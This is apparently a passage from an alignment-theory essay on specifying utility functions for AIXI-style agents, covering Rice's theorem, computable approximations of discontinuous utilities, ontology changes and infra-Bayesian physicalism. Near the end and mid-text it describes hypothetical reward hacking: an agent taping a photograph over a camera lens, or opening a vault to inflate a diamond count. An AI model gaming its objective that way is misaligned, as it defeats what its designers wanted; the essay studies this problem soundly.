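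The designers could write a reference simulation in which every diamond is labeled, and look for programs that behave the same way. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for this. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof shows that such a test would solve the halting problem. Suppose that programs that never output anything lack the property, and that some program A has it. (If programs that never output anything have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.) Given any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores its output, and then behaves exactly like A. Q has the property if P halts, because Q then behaves like A, and lacks it if P never halts, because Q then never outputs anything. Testing Q for the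 property would therefore reveal whether P halts.

An imperfect test may still be useful. For example, it could accept a program only after finding a proof that the program behaves like the reference simulation. If the proof system is sound, the test never accepts a wrong program, but it misses correct programs for which it finds no proof, and the agent would ignore any diamonds in them.

Testing output also fails in the case of the vault, because two programs can produce the same percepts for every sequence of actions even though one has a diamond in the vault and the other a glass copy. The designers therefore need to test a program's inner workings. Rice's theorem does not directly apply to such tests. Some are easy, such as checking whether the program's text contains the word "diamond", but it is hard to say which inner workings amount to a diamond.

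A program that fits the percepts may contain neither a diamond nor a copy. In a footnote to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth points out that even an excellent model of the world might leave out whatever AIXI doesn't perceive. Wyeth sees this as a way to run an approximately correct model with less computation, but it makes human values hard to locate in AIXI's models, which may not explicitly represent the people we care about.

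To save computation, a program might compute the vault's contents only when someone opens the door. A utility function that counts diamonds in the program's memory would then count the vault's diamond only while the door is open, which gives the agent a reason to open a vault that should stay closed.

It is unclear how much weight such programs would have. AIXI favours short programs rather than fast ones, and a program that simulates everything by the same laws may be shorter than one with exceptions for unseen places. But Hibbard suggests making the agent's model computable with Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also favours fast programs and would therefore give an advantage to programs that compute less.

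A commenter on Heinisch's comparison raised a related problem. If the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture to simulate, the utility function receives only approximations of the world's true state. The agent selects these approximations for predicting percepts, and there is no reason to expect them to be accurate about diamonds.

### When an approximation is good enough

Another commenter on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* objected to choosing values for computational convenience. A computable goal may be easier to pursue, but that doesn't make it the goal we have. A brain that can't evaluate its goal exactly may be approximating it, and any more powerful mind might have to do the same. Someone replied that real agents are computable and their judgements determine their utility functions, so there is nothing an uncomputable utility function could be derived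 from.

The first commenter is right that a program can pursue an uncomputable goal by approximating it. But a program can approximate a utility function to any desired accuracy on all histories only if the function is continuous.

If U is continuous on histories over a finite alphabet, then for any error bound ε > 0, some table with one rational number for each prefix of a long enough length H is a computable stand-in for U with worst-case error below ε. Such tables exist even for the discounted utility with Specker's weights, although no single program can produce them for every ε. Conversely, if U has computable stand-ins with arbitrarily small worst-case errors, then U is continuous, because the stand-ins are continuous and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

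An agent that maximises a stand-in with error at most e loses at most 2e of true expected utility, because the stand-in's expected value can be off by e for both the chosen policy and the best one. For the discounted utility with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a program that sums the first seven terms and adds 1/256, half of the remaining weight, has error at most 1/256, so an agent that maximises its output loses at most 1/128.

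For the ever-pressed utility, every computable stand-in V has a worst-case error of at least 1/2. Let v be the value of V on 0000…, where the true utility is 0. Since V is continuous, its value on a history with a single press is as close to v as we like if the press comes late enough. The true utility of that history is 1. The worst-case error is therefore at least as large as both |v| and |1 − v|, which can't both be below 1/2. A program that always prints 1/2 has a worst-case error of exactly 1/2, so no computable stand-in does better.

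The bound of 2e on the loss is useless here, since 2e is at least 1 and no agent can lose more than 1. In fact, every computable stand-in V can lead to a loss of nearly 1. If V rates some history with a single press no higher than 0000…, an agent that maximises V may choose never pressing over that history, and lose 1. Otherwise, V rates a press at step 1 higher than 0000…. A gamble that gives this press with a tiny probability p, and no press otherwise, is then rated slightly above 0000…. But V's rating of a single press approaches its rating of 0000… as the press comes later, so it rates a late enough press below the gamble. The agent then chooses the gamble, which has a true expected utility of p, over a press that is certain, and loses 1 − p.

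Approximating the utility from below does not avoid the bound, because the program's output after a fixed number of steps is itself a computable stand-in for the utility.

The bound concerns the worst case, which an agent may have reason to think unlikely. An agent that expects at least a 1% chance of a press at every step can safely replace "ever pressed" with "pressed within the first 459 steps", as long as that estimate is correct.

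A discontinuous utility can also have a continuous approximation that is more informative than a constant. Under the finite bonus for living forever, the utility of longer and longer lives approaches 1, but an endless life has utility 2. If we multiply the utility of every finite life by 1.5 and assign 1.5 to an endless life, the result is continuous and ranks all lives in the same order. Its error is at most 1/2, while the best constant is off by as much as 1. It still undervalues a small chance of living forever, so it can lead to bad choices between gambles.

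### When the agent's picture of physics changes

An ontology is the set of basic kinds of thing in a model of the world. If utility is a function of particle positions and the agent discovers that the world isn't made of particles, the function no longer has a valid input. Demski takes this as a reason to value events directly. Kosoy agrees that this is a problem but thinks we can solve it without giving up utility functions.

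In an exchange under Demski's post, Kosoy suggested defining utility in whatever terms suit it, such as people, and treating microscopic physics as finer detail in the agent's model of how people behave. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presented a formal theory of agents whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states. The kinds of physical state can vary between hypotheses. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe runs, and utility depends on those computations, so the utility function takes the same kind of input even when the physics changes.

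*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) treats the universe as having run a computation when, of all the conceivable answers, including wrong ones, only one is consistent with the physical history. The paper uses 7 × 9 as an example. If someone has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, only the answer 63 is consistent with the history, so the universe has run the computation. If several answers would be consistent with the history, it has not.

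This input does not depend on what an agent observes, so the agent can care about people nobody is observing. It is also the same for all such agents, which makes it easy to define when two of them have the same values. The 2025 post's formulation has only finitely many possible answers, so a program could store the utility function in a table. A goal about an endless series of computations, such as one that depends on whether any of them ever presses a button, would bring back the old difficulty.

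The theory suits some values better than others. Under it, where a computation runs makes no difference in itself, so a mind in a computer counts as much as the same mind in a brain, which many people would accept. But if the designers of the vault describe the diamond by a computation, a detailed simulation of the diamond would count as much as the real one.

The original version also had a restriction called the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy considered its main drawback. Infra-Bayesian agents hold a set of probability assignments and judge each action by the worst of them. The original bridge transform always included the possibility that the universe runs every computation. Suppose an agent can switch off a computer that is simulating someone in pain, and it values the outcome at −1 if the simulation runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the worst case the simulation runs whatever the agent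 does, so both actions are worth −1 and the agent has no reason to switch off the computer. The 2025 post removes the restriction by introducing a new bridge transform that starts from the possibilities with the fewest computations.

Demski doubts that human values fit any fixed set of terms. People switch between ways of describing the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and combining the values expressed in each takes philosophical work. Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends with a function of some specific set of things. Kosoy replied that a theory of ideal agents doesn't have to explain this. Humans are only partly coherent, and an AI system could model their preferences as changing over time and learn how they change.

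Kosoy's position is more developed than Demski's because it specifies what the utility function takes as input and how the agent chooses. Demski's position allows for values that people have not finished working out. Neither gives a designer the utility function itself. Kosoy says it is clear that a model of what counts as a person exists, but not that anyone can write it out.

### What the constraints let through

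Wyeth is similarly cautious about *AIXI with general utility functions*, written with Hutter. Wyeth hopes to place some constraints on reasonable utility functions, but doesn't expect writing down a safe and useful one to be easy, and says the paper doesn't address that problem directly.

A utility function for the vault can meet the constraints without capturing the goal of guarding the diamond. The discounted count of camera images is bounded, continuous and computable. It guarantees that a best policy exists, and an agent can learn a nearly best policy for it from finitely many trials in any environment with finitely many states. But an agent that maximises it tapes a photograph over the lens. A constant utility function has the same properties and gives the agent no reason to tape up a photograph or to guard the diamond.
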